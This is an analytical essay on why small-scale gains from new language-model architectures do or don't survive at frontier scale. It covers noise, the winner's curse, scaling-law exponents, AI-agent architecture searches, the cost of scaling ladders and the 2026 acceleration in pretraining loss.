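In the 2022 comparison, the large Universal Transformer needed 20 percent fewer operations per pass than the large plain Transformer. But it completed only 1.6 training steps per second, compared with 3.6 for the plain model, so it performed operations at about 36 percent of the plain model's rate. A design with that relative rate and a gain of 1.5 per FLOP would have a gain per dollar of 1.5 × 0.36, or about 0.54. Reaching the same loss would cost nearly twice as much as with the old design.

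Hooker (2020) used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Capsule networks, a proposed alternative to standard convolutional networks, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors and other chips optimized for matrix multiplication.

Deep neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but processors were still too slow at matrix multiplication. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

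Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. A chip makes commercial sense only if it is used for more than three years, so manufacturers favour established designs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimized for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to prove an idea lost out because of the available hardware, since nobody can see how it would have done on different hardware.

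Better software can sometimes remove a new architecture's speed disadvantage. Xie and colleagues count three vectors moved in or out of memory per block for an ordinary residual connection and about 34 for hyper-connections with four streams, although hyper-connections add very little arithmetic. After the team rewrote the code to combine operations and overlap communication with computation, their constrained version of hyper-connections trained only slightly more slowly than the ordinary model. A laboratory that timed only a simple implementation might have rejected the design.

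### Why some gains hold and others grow

A gain holds if the change saves the same fraction of compute at every size. The Transformer's later refinements and a properly tuned Muon seem to do roughly this.

A gain can grow with scale if the change removes a limit that matters more for larger models and datasets. A small language model mostly learns common words and short phrases, which need little memory. Once a model has learned those, more of the remaining improvement depends on information from further back in the text, which an LSTM retains poorly. Chen and colleagues attribute the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, citing the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. But Gundlach and colleagues found a growing gain with only 128 tokens of context, so very long contexts can't be the whole explanation.

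Depth may create a similar limit. In a pre-norm Transformer, every block adds its output to a vector that keeps getting longer. If the outputs have equal lengths and unrelated directions, the vector's length after L blocks is proportional to √L. The tenth block's output is then about 32 percent as long as the vector, and the hundredth block's is only 10 percent as long. Later blocks therefore have less influence, a problem known as the curse of depth.

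Chen and colleagues think the gains from their two designs, extra normalization and deepening during training, grew with compute because the designs increased the network's usable depth. The evidence that the gains grow is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. For deepening during training, they estimate a gain of 1.8 at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs and project 2.7 at 10^25, more than 8,000 times as much compute.

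### Does data or architecture set the exponent?

In an early theory, how quickly loss falls as a model grows depends mainly on the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suppose that data vary in d independent ways and that a network with N parameters divides the possibilities into about N regions. Halving the width of every region takes 2^d times as many parameters. If the network makes a linear approximation within each region, its error is proportional to the square of the region's width, and the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The reducible loss is therefore proportional to N^(−4/d), or N^(−0.1) when d = 40.

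Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, confirmed this relationship on artificial data but found it less clear on real images. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent a lot, while merging their 100 categories into fewer, broader ones did not. The exponent also rose with the network's width up to a point, so architecture had some effect.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead treats learning as acquiring separate skills, starting with the most frequently used. If the kth skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the loss that remains after learning n skills is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as N^(−α), where N is the model's parameter count.

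In this model, an architecture that stored every skill in half the parameters would have a constant advantage. An architecture would change the exponent only if it changed how many times more parameters a rare skill takes than a common one. The evidence from real language models is tentative. Michaud and colleagues found skill frequencies that roughly fit the theory, but most predictions seemed to depend on several skills at once.

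*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found similar scaling laws in networks trained on random walks through graphs, even when the data contained no power laws. Skill frequencies therefore can't be the only source of scaling laws. The exponent for dataset size still depended on the data, falling as the data became more complex.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that current language models all share the same exponents, which come from general features such as the softmax. They predict an exponent of 1/3 for both model size and data. The formula pq/(p+q) then gives 1/6 for compute, close to the 0.154 from the 2022 study of model size and data. On this view, most changes to architecture, including mixture-of-experts, affect only the coefficients.

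That conflicts with Chen and colleagues' results, though Liu and Gore say that sufficiently different systems could have other exponents. The disagreement is hard to settle because the differences measured between Transformers are small and come from a limited range of compute.

### The cases that nobody publishes

We can't estimate how often small-scale gains survive by counting the table's rows, because companies rarely report failed scale-ups, and the failures they do publish often come with a solution. Xie and colleagues described the instability of hyper-connections in the paper that introduced their fix for it, and MiniMax described the weakness of its hybrids when explaining what it had chosen instead. The table therefore probably overrepresents problems that someone managed to fix.

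Successes can go unreported too. Xie and colleagues say that larger in-house runs confirmed their results but give no figures, and other companies may keep their best designs secret. Researchers seldom scale up designs that do badly in small tests, so other methods like multi-token prediction may have gone unnoticed.

Tay and colleagues suggested that the risk of scaling new designs might explain why most leading language models in 2022 used "relatively vanilla architectures". That pattern could mean that most new designs had failed in large private tests, or that few companies had been willing to pay for such tests.

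## Would noisy small-scale tests delay recognition of a breakthrough?

Most new designs bring no real improvement, so even a fairly accurate test produces many false positives. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate designs, of which only 10 are real improvements, and its test passes 80 percent of the real ones and 5 percent of the rest. Then 8 real improvements and about 50 worthless changes pass. Researchers therefore have good reason to distrust a positive result, even when it comes from a genuine breakthrough.

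Testing the survivors again helps quickly:

| Rounds passed | Real improvements left | Worthless changes left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 98% |

But each round also misses a fifth of the remaining real improvements, so about half are lost after three rounds. A laboratory could instead keep any design that passes two out of three tests. It would then keep 9 of the 10 real improvements, and 56 percent of the designs it kept would be real improvements. This would take about 2,100 tests instead of 1,070, because every design that fails its first test gets another.

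These figures assume that errors in different rounds are independent. Suppose that 10 of the 50 false alarms come from a poorly tuned baseline, and the laboratory uses the same baseline every time. Those 10 pass every round, and after three rounds they outnumber the real improvements two to one. Misses can also repeat, because a design that helps only large models will fail a small test however often the laboratory runs it. A second round is much more useful if it changes something that could have caused the first result, such as the code, the baseline's settings or the size of the model.

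### Noise compared with the size of the gain

In the 2021 retest by Narang and colleagues, the run-to-run standard deviation of the loss was 0.005. With that much noise, if a laboratory knows its baseline's loss exactly and tries 100 changes that do nothing, the best result will look better than the baseline by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.0125. This apparent gain grows slowly with more attempts, reaching about 0.019 for 10,000 such changes.

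To compare this with a real improvement, we can convert a compute-equivalent gain g into a difference in loss. If the reducible loss is R and the scaling exponent is α, the gain lowers the loss by

R × (1 − g^(−α))

With R = 1.5 and the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured for a modern Transformer, the results are:

| Compute-equivalent gain | Reduction in loss | In standard deviations of 0.005 |
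|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.013 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 0.046 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.094 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 58 |

A 1.1-fold gain is about as large as the gain that the luckiest of 100 worthless changes would appear to give, so noise can easily hide it. A tenfold gain is more than 20 times as large as that lucky result. These figures are only illustrative, because the noise and the exponent come from different kinds of model and the reducible loss is an assumption. But even if the noise were five times as large, the luckiest of the 100 worthless changes would still look less than a quarter as good as a tenfold gain.

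Scores on capability tests are much noisier than loss, as the early tests of Canon layers showed. Researchers can reduce the noise by measuring how much probability a model gives to the correct answer's text instead of counting right answers. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared the two approaches on 30 benchmarks. On almost all of them, the probability measure in models with 150 million parameters better predicted which models would do best at 1 billion parameters.

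### Winners by luck

Real candidates differ in quality, so the best result in a batch is usually part merit and part luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the two parts. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, e that of the measurement noise, and κ the number of standard deviations by which the best of K random draws is expected to exceed the average. For K = 4, κ is about 1.03, and for K = 100 it is about 2.5. The best-looking candidate then leads the average by

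κ·√(s² + e²)

and the part of that lead due to luck is

κ·e²/√(s² + e²)

If a laboratory tests 100 candidates with noise of 0.005, and the true effects also have a standard deviation of 0.005, the winner will appear to lead by 0.018, and half of that lead is luck. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02, the apparent lead is 0.052 and only 0.003 of it is luck. A laboratory that tries very different ideas is therefore less likely to be misled by noise than one that tries small variations on a single design.

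The formula assumes that the laboratory measures the baseline again for each batch. If it measures the baseline only once, any error in that measurement affects every comparison. For example, if the baseline happens to perform worse than usual in that one measurement, all the candidates look better than they are.

Hu and Tang studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept each version that scored higher. When the models used the same 16 questions to choose between versions, their final scores on those questions were 13 to 20 points higher than their accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An automated search for architectures chooses winners in the same way, although this experiment tested only instructions.

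A candidate that wins by luck can also delay recognition of the next improvement, because it becomes the new baseline and later candidates have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang saw results consistent with this, though they did not isolate the cause. By the earlier figures, a baseline score inflated by 0.0125 would hide almost all of a 1.1-fold gain but very little of a tenfold one. Retraining the winner and the old baseline with new random seeds removes the lucky advantage on average.

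### Breakthroughs that small tests would miss

Noise is unlikely to hide a breakthrough that brings a large gain in small models. A more serious danger is that a small test produces a clear result that is wrong for large models.

*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) gives an example involving training data. Models with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based dataset than after 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes were better by 0.139 in loss, nearly 28 times the standard deviation in Google's retest. Measuring the small models more precisely would not have revealed the reversal, because it depends on how much the results of each choice change as the model grows.

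Multi-token prediction is the clearest architectural example, since it made small models worse at programming and large ones better. Small tests can also lead researchers to reject a design that needs unusual settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer, once the batch size exceeded 128. However, they cite later work in which the right settings almost closed the gap with Adam, which researchers had long considered better for Transformers.

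Other breakthroughs might go unnoticed because nobody measures what they improve. A design that made a model much better at following several steps without writing them down would hardly change its scores on most standard tests. Even models with 8 billion parameters did too poorly on Allen-Zhu's two-step questions to give a reliable ranking of designs. Larger models might learn to answer those, but Allen-Zhu expects them to then fail at three-step questions, so the same problem would return, and the tests would take more compute.

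### Can a better exponent be seen early?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that gains which grow with compute are inherently hard to identify early. Such a gain may look modest in a small model, so a laboratory would have to use a lot of compute to learn how important it is. A change might even harm small models and help only larger ones. If they are right, a shortage of compute would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

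Their own results only partly support this argument. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was already 7.9-fold in their easiest comparison, which any competent team would notice. They also found the difference in exponents using models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that training models of a few well-separated sizes, each carefully tuned, can show which design scales better, as in their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. They also recommend looking for signs of error. If no scaling law appears, for example, the settings or the code are probably at fault.

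How well this works depends on the difference in exponents. Suppose a new design has an exponent of 0.093 and the old one 0.067, as with the Transformer and the LSTM. The table shows the new design's compute-equivalent gain in two hypothetical cases, one where it catches up with the old design at 10^18 FLOPs and one where it catches up at 10^22.

| Compute of the old design | Gain if equal at 10^18 | Gain if equal at 10^22 |
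|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 10^20 | 3.6 | 0.28 |
| 10^22 | 13 | 1 |
| 10^26 | about 170 | 13 |

A lab that tested only at 10^18 FLOPs would see no benefit in the first case and would firmly reject the design in the second. Testing at both 10^18 and 10^20 would be much more informative. In the first case, if the reducible loss starts at 1.5, the new design's loss would be about 0.12 lower than the baseline's at the larger budget, a difference far larger than the noise. In the second case, the new design would still be behind, but its disadvantage would have shrunk from 13-fold to 3.6-fold. The lab would need to notice this trend and be willing to continue with a design that had lost every test.

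Smaller differences in exponents are harder to detect. If the old exponent is 0.093 and the new one 0.098, and the designs start out equal at 10^18 FLOPs, the new design leads by only 0.022 at 10^20, which imperfect tuning could easily hide. But the eventual gain is also smaller, about 2.6 at 10^26. So the differences that matter most are also the easiest to detect, provided that each design keeps following its own curve.

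Small experiments can't establish that the curves will continue. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) makes this point about all research on small stand-ins for large models. Researchers assume that the results carry over, and only additional experiments at larger scale can check that assumption. A favourable slope is a good reason to run those experiments.

### What testing at several sizes costs

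*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 training datasets and found that picking the better of two datasets from results at a single small size, 150 million parameters, gave the right choice for 1 billion parameters about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure may be different for architectures, for which nobody has published a comparable experiment.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard procedure for testing architectures at several sizes. ArchSpace is a public platform where researchers register a design, publish all their runs, including failures, and have others review the evidence. Researchers train the new design and a baseline at five budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs and fit a scaling law to each design's results. A design that does well is then trained at 1 billion parameters on about 150 billion tokens, and after that on long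 texts.

The smaller runs add little compute. One run at each of the five budgets takes 1.44 × 10^20 FLOPs in total, and the largest run accounts for 69 percent of that. Tuning takes much more compute. In the simplest version of the procedure, researchers reuse the baseline's model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes. In the most thorough version, they try four to six model sizes at each budget and, for example, 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for each model size. That makes 64 to 96 runs per budget, or roughly 10^22 FLOPs in total. The final test with 1 billion parameters takes about a tenth as much.

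Wang and colleagues suggest reusing the baseline's settings when the new design resembles it. This is sensible, but an unusual design needs its own tuning, so testing it fairly takes far more compute than testing a minor variation. An academic group without that compute may have to limit itself to minor changes or test radical ones unfairly.

Even thorough tuning leaves some error. The scaling laws Wang and colleagues fitted to their two baselines differed from the measured losses by about 0.25 percent on average. At a loss of 3, that would be 0.0075, which is more than half the loss reduction from a 1.1-fold gain but negligible compared with the reduction from a tenfold gain.

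Synthetic tasks are a cheaper way to look for benefits that ordinary text hides. Allen-Zhu estimates that a synthetic run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than ordinary pretraining. Synthetic tasks are best suited to finding candidates, since a design can do well on an artificial skill that matters little in practice.

### Successive halving

Laboratories can save compute by stopping weak candidates early. The best-known method is successive halving, which starts every candidate on a small amount of compute, drops the worse half, doubles the amount for each remaining candidate and repeats. With 64 candidates, the first round might give each of them one unit of compute. The second round then gives two units to each of 32 candidates, and so on until two candidates get 32 units each. Every round uses 64 units, so the six rounds use 384. Giving all 64 candidates 32 units each would use 2,048.

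The method works well when early rankings resemble final ones. If the curves cross, it can eliminate the eventual winner before the crossing. The design in the earlier table that overtakes its rival at 10^22 FLOPs would probably not survive the first round. In *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves from other kinds of machine learning, successive halving was significantly worse at picking the best method from a group whose curves often crossed than from one whose curves rarely did.

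Ranking candidates by their predicted final result instead of their current one may help. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that choosing settings by the lowest current loss worked well very early in training, but choosing by predicted final loss worked better for most of the run. However, the prediction method in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (2025) learns from complete training curves, between 8 and 64 of them in the experiments, and producing these takes compute away from new candidates. The curves of familiar designs may also be a poor guide to the curve of a radically different one.

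A laboratory could also reserve some places in each round for candidates that are behind but catching up. This would cost more, and most of these candidates would fail, but a design like multi-token prediction would have a chance to advance.

### Architecture search by AI agents

AI agents can now propose, code and test designs themselves, which lets researchers screen far more candidates. The published results are useful evidence about small-scale screening because some teams retested the winning designs in larger models.

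*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-ARCH, a system built to improve DeltaNet, a linear model similar to Gated DeltaNet but without the fading memory. Its agents tested 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters, each trained on a billion tokens. The search combined three scores: training loss, results on standard tests, and another language model's rating of the design.

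| Stage | Designs |
|---|---|
| Tested at 20 million parameters | 1,773 |
| Beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks | 1,350 |
| Retested at 340 million | about 150 |
| Counted as state of the art at 340 million | 105 |
| Trained at 1.3 billion | 5 |

A striking three-quarters of the designs beat the baseline. One likely reason is that the agents usually modified designs that had already beaten it. Xu and colleagues also compared all the designs with the same baseline, DeltaNet, so an unlucky result for DeltaNet would have made every design look better.

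All five finalists still had a higher average than DeltaNet at 1.3 billion parameters, but the differences were small. DeltaNet averaged 51.0 over 14 tests, and the finalists ranged from 51.1 to 52.0. The human-designed Mamba2 scored 51.4. The finalists led DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests the agents had used during the search, but by only 0.29 on six new tests. Some loss is normal when researchers choose the best of many candidates. The finalists also trained 18 to 32 percent more slowly than DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues compared the designs after the same number of tokens, and comparing them after the same training time could erase much or all of the advantage.

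Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simpler system called autoresearch in March 2026. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, they made training 11 percent faster. If all 20 contributed equally, each made training about half a percent faster, which would be very hard to distinguish from noise in a single run. We can't tell from the combined result which changes helped.

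Many of the changes were adjustments to settings. A list of improvements from one autoresearch run, reproduced by the website Garry's List, includes a smaller batch size, higher learning rates for some parameters and longer learning rate decay. Others affected the architecture, such as narrower attention windows. Without repeating the runs, nobody could confirm the website's claim that every change the agent kept had helped and that it was right to discard the rest.

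Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch mostly rediscovered older methods of automated search. Karpathy replied that earlier architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because an AI agent can write any code and learn from previous experiments. That is too harsh, since one of the older methods found Primer's short convolutions. But the older searches chose from building blocks that people had specified in advance, which limited how surprising their discoveries could be.

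A newer search used stronger agents and fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering. The team evaluated 63 designs with 150 million parameters, starting from Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent successor to Gated DeltaNet. The best one, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a memory vector that is the same for every query. When the model makes an error, it first corrects this vector and then uses the larger matrix memory to fix what remains.

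Liu and colleagues trained both designs again at 1.3 billion parameters with the same compute:

| Measure | Gated DeltaNet-2, 150M | New design, 150M | Gated DeltaNet-2, 1.3B | New design, 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 34.9 | 33.8 | 16.1 | 15.7 |
| Common-sense reasoning | 43.6 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 54.5 |
| Retrieval from artificial texts | 25.8 | 29.8 | 66.9 | 67.3 |
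| Retrieval from real texts | – | – | 32.5 | 33.4 |

The new design was ahead on all four measures at the larger size, so its overall advantage held. Its lead in artificial retrieval shrank from 4 points to less than half a point, while its reasoning score went from slightly behind to almost 2 points ahead. Because scores shifted this much in both directions, the overall result is more convincing than any one score. The table leaves out the quick retrieval test that guided the agents during the search, on which the design had scored 50.0 against 28.9. That test used fewer examples and a different scoring method, so luck is only one possible reason for the much smaller lead in the full evaluation.

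The choice of goal also mattered. In a separate search, Liu and colleagues rewarded the agents only for predicting text. Compared with Context-First DeltaNet, the winning design was much better on one of the two text collections used in the search, but worse on the other and on reasoning and retrieval. Agents rewarded only for predicting text could therefore miss a design that mainly improves other abilities. But each kind of search ran only once, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

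In all these searches, the changes that were retested brought modest gains. The architecture searches stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, so nobody knows how their winners would perform in a frontier training run. We also don't know how many good designs the small tests rejected, because the teams retested only the winners.

Karpathy expects laboratories to let groups of agents tune small models and then "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". This should uncover gains that are visible in small models faster, since agents can repeat runs, tune each design and try many more ideas. It would do little to uncover designs that are worse in small models but better in large ones if the agents discard everything that loses at the smallest size.

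*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) is a case study of a search under such a rule. Over ten weeks, one agent ran about 100 experiments on image recognition models, keeping a change only if it beat the current best. The agent mostly proposed small, safe changes, and a single early idea produced about 80 percent of the total improvement on CIFAR-10, a small image dataset. Some choices that worked on small problems were wrong for larger ones. Safdar and Saadeldin blame the rule more than the agent. They suggest setting aside part of the budget for bold ideas, developing several designs in parallel and rechecking old decisions whenever the scale changes, but they have not yet tested these suggestions.

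## How labs come to trust a new architecture

When a design wins in small tests, a lab has to decide whether to risk a very expensive training run on it. Labs usually train the design at a series of increasing sizes, often called a scaling ladder, and use the smaller models to predict the loss of the next one. If the predictions remain accurate, they use the design in a frontier model.

### Predicting a run before paying for it

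DeepSeek published some of the tests behind one such commitment in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It tried multi-token prediction in a model with 15.7 billion parameters and in another with 228.7 billion, and trained the larger one on 540 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The larger test model was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters. If the test model had the same number, training it took about 7 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 2 percent of the compute used for the final run.

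OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a longer extrapolation. OpenAI fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss to smaller models trained in the same way, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the team used this law to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code.

An accurate loss prediction is good evidence that a training method will keep following its scaling curve. Choosing between two methods is harder because the lab needs to know the difference between their curves. Suppose the reducible loss at frontier scale is 0.3 and the scaling exponent is 0.1. A compute-equivalent gain of 1.4 lowers the loss by only 0.01, while a tenfold gain lowers it by 0.06. The lab will rarely pay for a second frontier run with the old design, so it has to compare the new model's loss with a prediction of the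 old design's loss. An error of 0.01 in that prediction could hide the smaller gain even after the new model has been trained.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that labs rely on loss for these decisions partly because it can predict a model's strength after pretraining. According to Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also trusted loss and perplexity over task benchmarks. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's training, said in an interview published by OpenAI in 2025 that the project began about two years before the model's release and included a large trial run. Even so, some of the changes scaled better or worse than the team had predicted.

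A lab also can't tell from a missed prediction alone what went wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a 2025 talk that whenever scaling had seemed to break, the cause had turned out to be a mistake in training. A team with that experience will look for a bug before it gives up on a design, which protects good ideas but takes time.

### What a ladder costs

Suppose a lab plans a frontier run of 10^26 FLOPs that will take 100 days. It wants to compare a new design with its current one at every tenfold step from 10^21 FLOPs upward. Small models need more tuning, so it tries many settings at the smallest scale and one at the largest. It gives these tests a fifth as many processors as the final run will use.

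| Compute per run | Runs per design | Compute for both designs, as a share of the final run | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 64 | 0.13% | 0.6 |
| 10^22 | 16 | 0.32% | 1.6 |
| 10^23 | 4 | 0.8% | 4 |
| 10^24 | 2 | 4% | 20 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 20% | 100 |
| Total | | about 25% | about 126 |

If the researchers also need two weeks after each step to study the results and fix problems, the whole ladder takes about six and a half months. Most of the compute and time go to the top step. A lab that stops at 10^24 FLOPs uses 5 percent of the final run's compute and finishes in less than three months, but it has to extrapolate over a factor of 100 instead of 10. Good measurements of the current design from an earlier project would cut the compute roughly in half.

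Labs spend more on experiments than on final training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Less than half of that $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models.

A lab with four times as much compute for experiments as for its final run could complete the full ladder about 16 times, or the shorter one about 76 times. It can save compute by testing several changes together at the top of the ladder, but if the combined model performs worse than expected, the lab won't know which change was responsible.

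### Failing and waiting

In this example, skipping the top step saves 20 percent of a final run's compute, but if the design then fails completely, the lab loses the whole run. Assuming the top step would have caught the failure, skipping it saves compute on average if the chance of failure is below 20 percent.

The calculation for time is different. The top step and its analysis take 114 days, while a failed frontier run takes 100, so a lab that only wanted to finish as soon as possible would skip the step even if it expected the frontier run to fail. The comparison would change if the lab gave the tests more processors, or if the failure was a weakness that appeared only after later training, as it did with MiniMax's hybrids.

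Labs can also train the next model with the old design while they test the new one on spare processors. This avoids most of the risk, but it delays the new design by one generation of models. The delay matters more when the gain is larger. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate Gundlach and colleagues used, a 1.1-fold gain equals about three and a half weeks of growth, which is less time than the top step takes. A tenfold gain equals nearly 20 months of growth, so a lab that waits a generation could give a rival a large lead.

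### Years or months?

One view is that labs will be slow to adopt even a real breakthrough. Their researchers have seen many small-scale gains disappear at larger scale, so they will want evidence from models near frontier scale, and few ideas get enough compute to be tested there. A lab that does adopt a new design may adopt it only partly, for example by using a new kind of layer alongside full attention.

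The mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and data lasted from 2020 to 2022, although correcting it required no new invention. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests that the correction took this long because finding the error required many expensive runs, and because the error made little difference until training runs became very large. According to Forethought, the old and new rules are about equally good at 10^20 FLOPs, but the new one brings a gain of tenfold or more at frontier scale. On this account, labs found the improvement fairly soon after it became valuable.

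The opposing view is that a large gain would be obvious at every step of the ladder, and labs would adopt it within months. The time from publication to a frontier run has varied widely. Multi-token prediction reached DeepSeek-V3 about eight months after the paper by Gloeckle and colleagues, while SwiGLU took about two years to reach Google's PaLM. Development inside a lab can also be quick. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that a team needed several months to turn one researcher's idea for more memory-efficient attention into a working method.

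In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every frontier company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less compute. He said that many of these reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. He guessed that the total gain was about fourfold a year. Four gains of 1.2 and one of 2 would produce that if they multiplied.

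Byrnes doubts the total, and estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, brought a gain of less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. Amodei's figure may include better data and better use of hardware, some of which could be double-counted. For example, when a company adds chips, the share of their capacity it can use may fall from 60 to 40 percent. If engineers bring it back to 60 percent, they could call this a 1.5-fold gain, even though the chips were already counted as extra compute. Byrnes acknowledges having no experience of training language models, and Amodei has access to far more evidence. But on both accounts tenfold gains are rare, so labs have had little practice in recognizing them.

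AI agents could shorten the process, but mostly the parts that don't depend on compute. If they cut the analysis after each step from two weeks to about a day and a half, the full ladder would take about 133 days instead of 196, and the shorter ladder would take 32 instead of 82. AI labour therefore helps most if a lab is willing to trust results from runs that use 1 percent of the final run's compute.

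When a gain is already large in small models, I think the argument for adopting the architecture quickly outweighs the record of failures. Most of those failures involved modest gains, which poor tuning or an unlucky choice of test could easily produce. A lab has much less reason to doubt a tenfold advantage that persists through several increases in model size. The argument for slow adoption is stronger when the gain is small or negative in the smallest models.

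### Gains that arrive all at once

A gain that grows with compute could reach the public as a sudden jump. In the earlier example, a design catches up with its rival at 10^22 FLOPs and has a 13-fold gain at 10^26. A lab that first used this design in a frontier run would get the equivalent of nearly two years of growth in compute from a single model.

If the lab had not dropped the design at the smallest scale, where it still trails, the lab would see the gain nearly double at each step up the ladder and so have plenty of warning. Outsiders would get no warning unless the lab published its tests.

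Forethought points out that such an algorithm might bring a threefold gain if researchers find it today but a 100-fold gain if they find it later. With the exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer, and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, a threefold gain would grow to about ninefold in two years and take more than six years to reach 100-fold. A delay of a few months would add much less.

More compute also makes such a gain harder to overlook. In Forethought's example, if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a very bad implementation would beat the LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. This limits how long such a breakthrough could go unnoticed, if somebody tries it at a large enough scale.

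Ordinary improvements can also cause a jump if a lab saves them up. Ten independent gains of 1.2x would multiply to about 6x, although gains usually overlap. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn that companies under a cap on pretraining loss would keep finding better algorithms without using them. A company that later broke the cap could then catch up very quickly.

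### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

OpenAI's recent models may be an example of such a release of stored-up progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) lists the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

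Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other fits give a ratio between about 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of work by METR, Cotra and Denain's AI evaluation organisation.

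The ratio is large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came mainly from later training stages, especially training models to reason.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) argues that this history largely explains the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its problems with large runs, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used compute that it previously couldn't use well.

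If that is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the underlying pace. According to the two fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.12 over the next nine months. The average over the four years is about 0.047 a year, less than a third of the recent rate.

Anthropic's losses offer some support for this explanation. Techkoll reports that these losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. If a new idea had spread through the whole industry, the two companies' losses should have changed in more similar ways. But the companies used different test data, so their curves are hard to compare.

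Neither OpenAI's post nor METR's analysis identifies the cause. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOPs, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. The plot would still not separate the effect of architecture from that of data or optimizers. Measurement problems could also explain part of the pattern. Mowshowitz mentions the small amount of test data and a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

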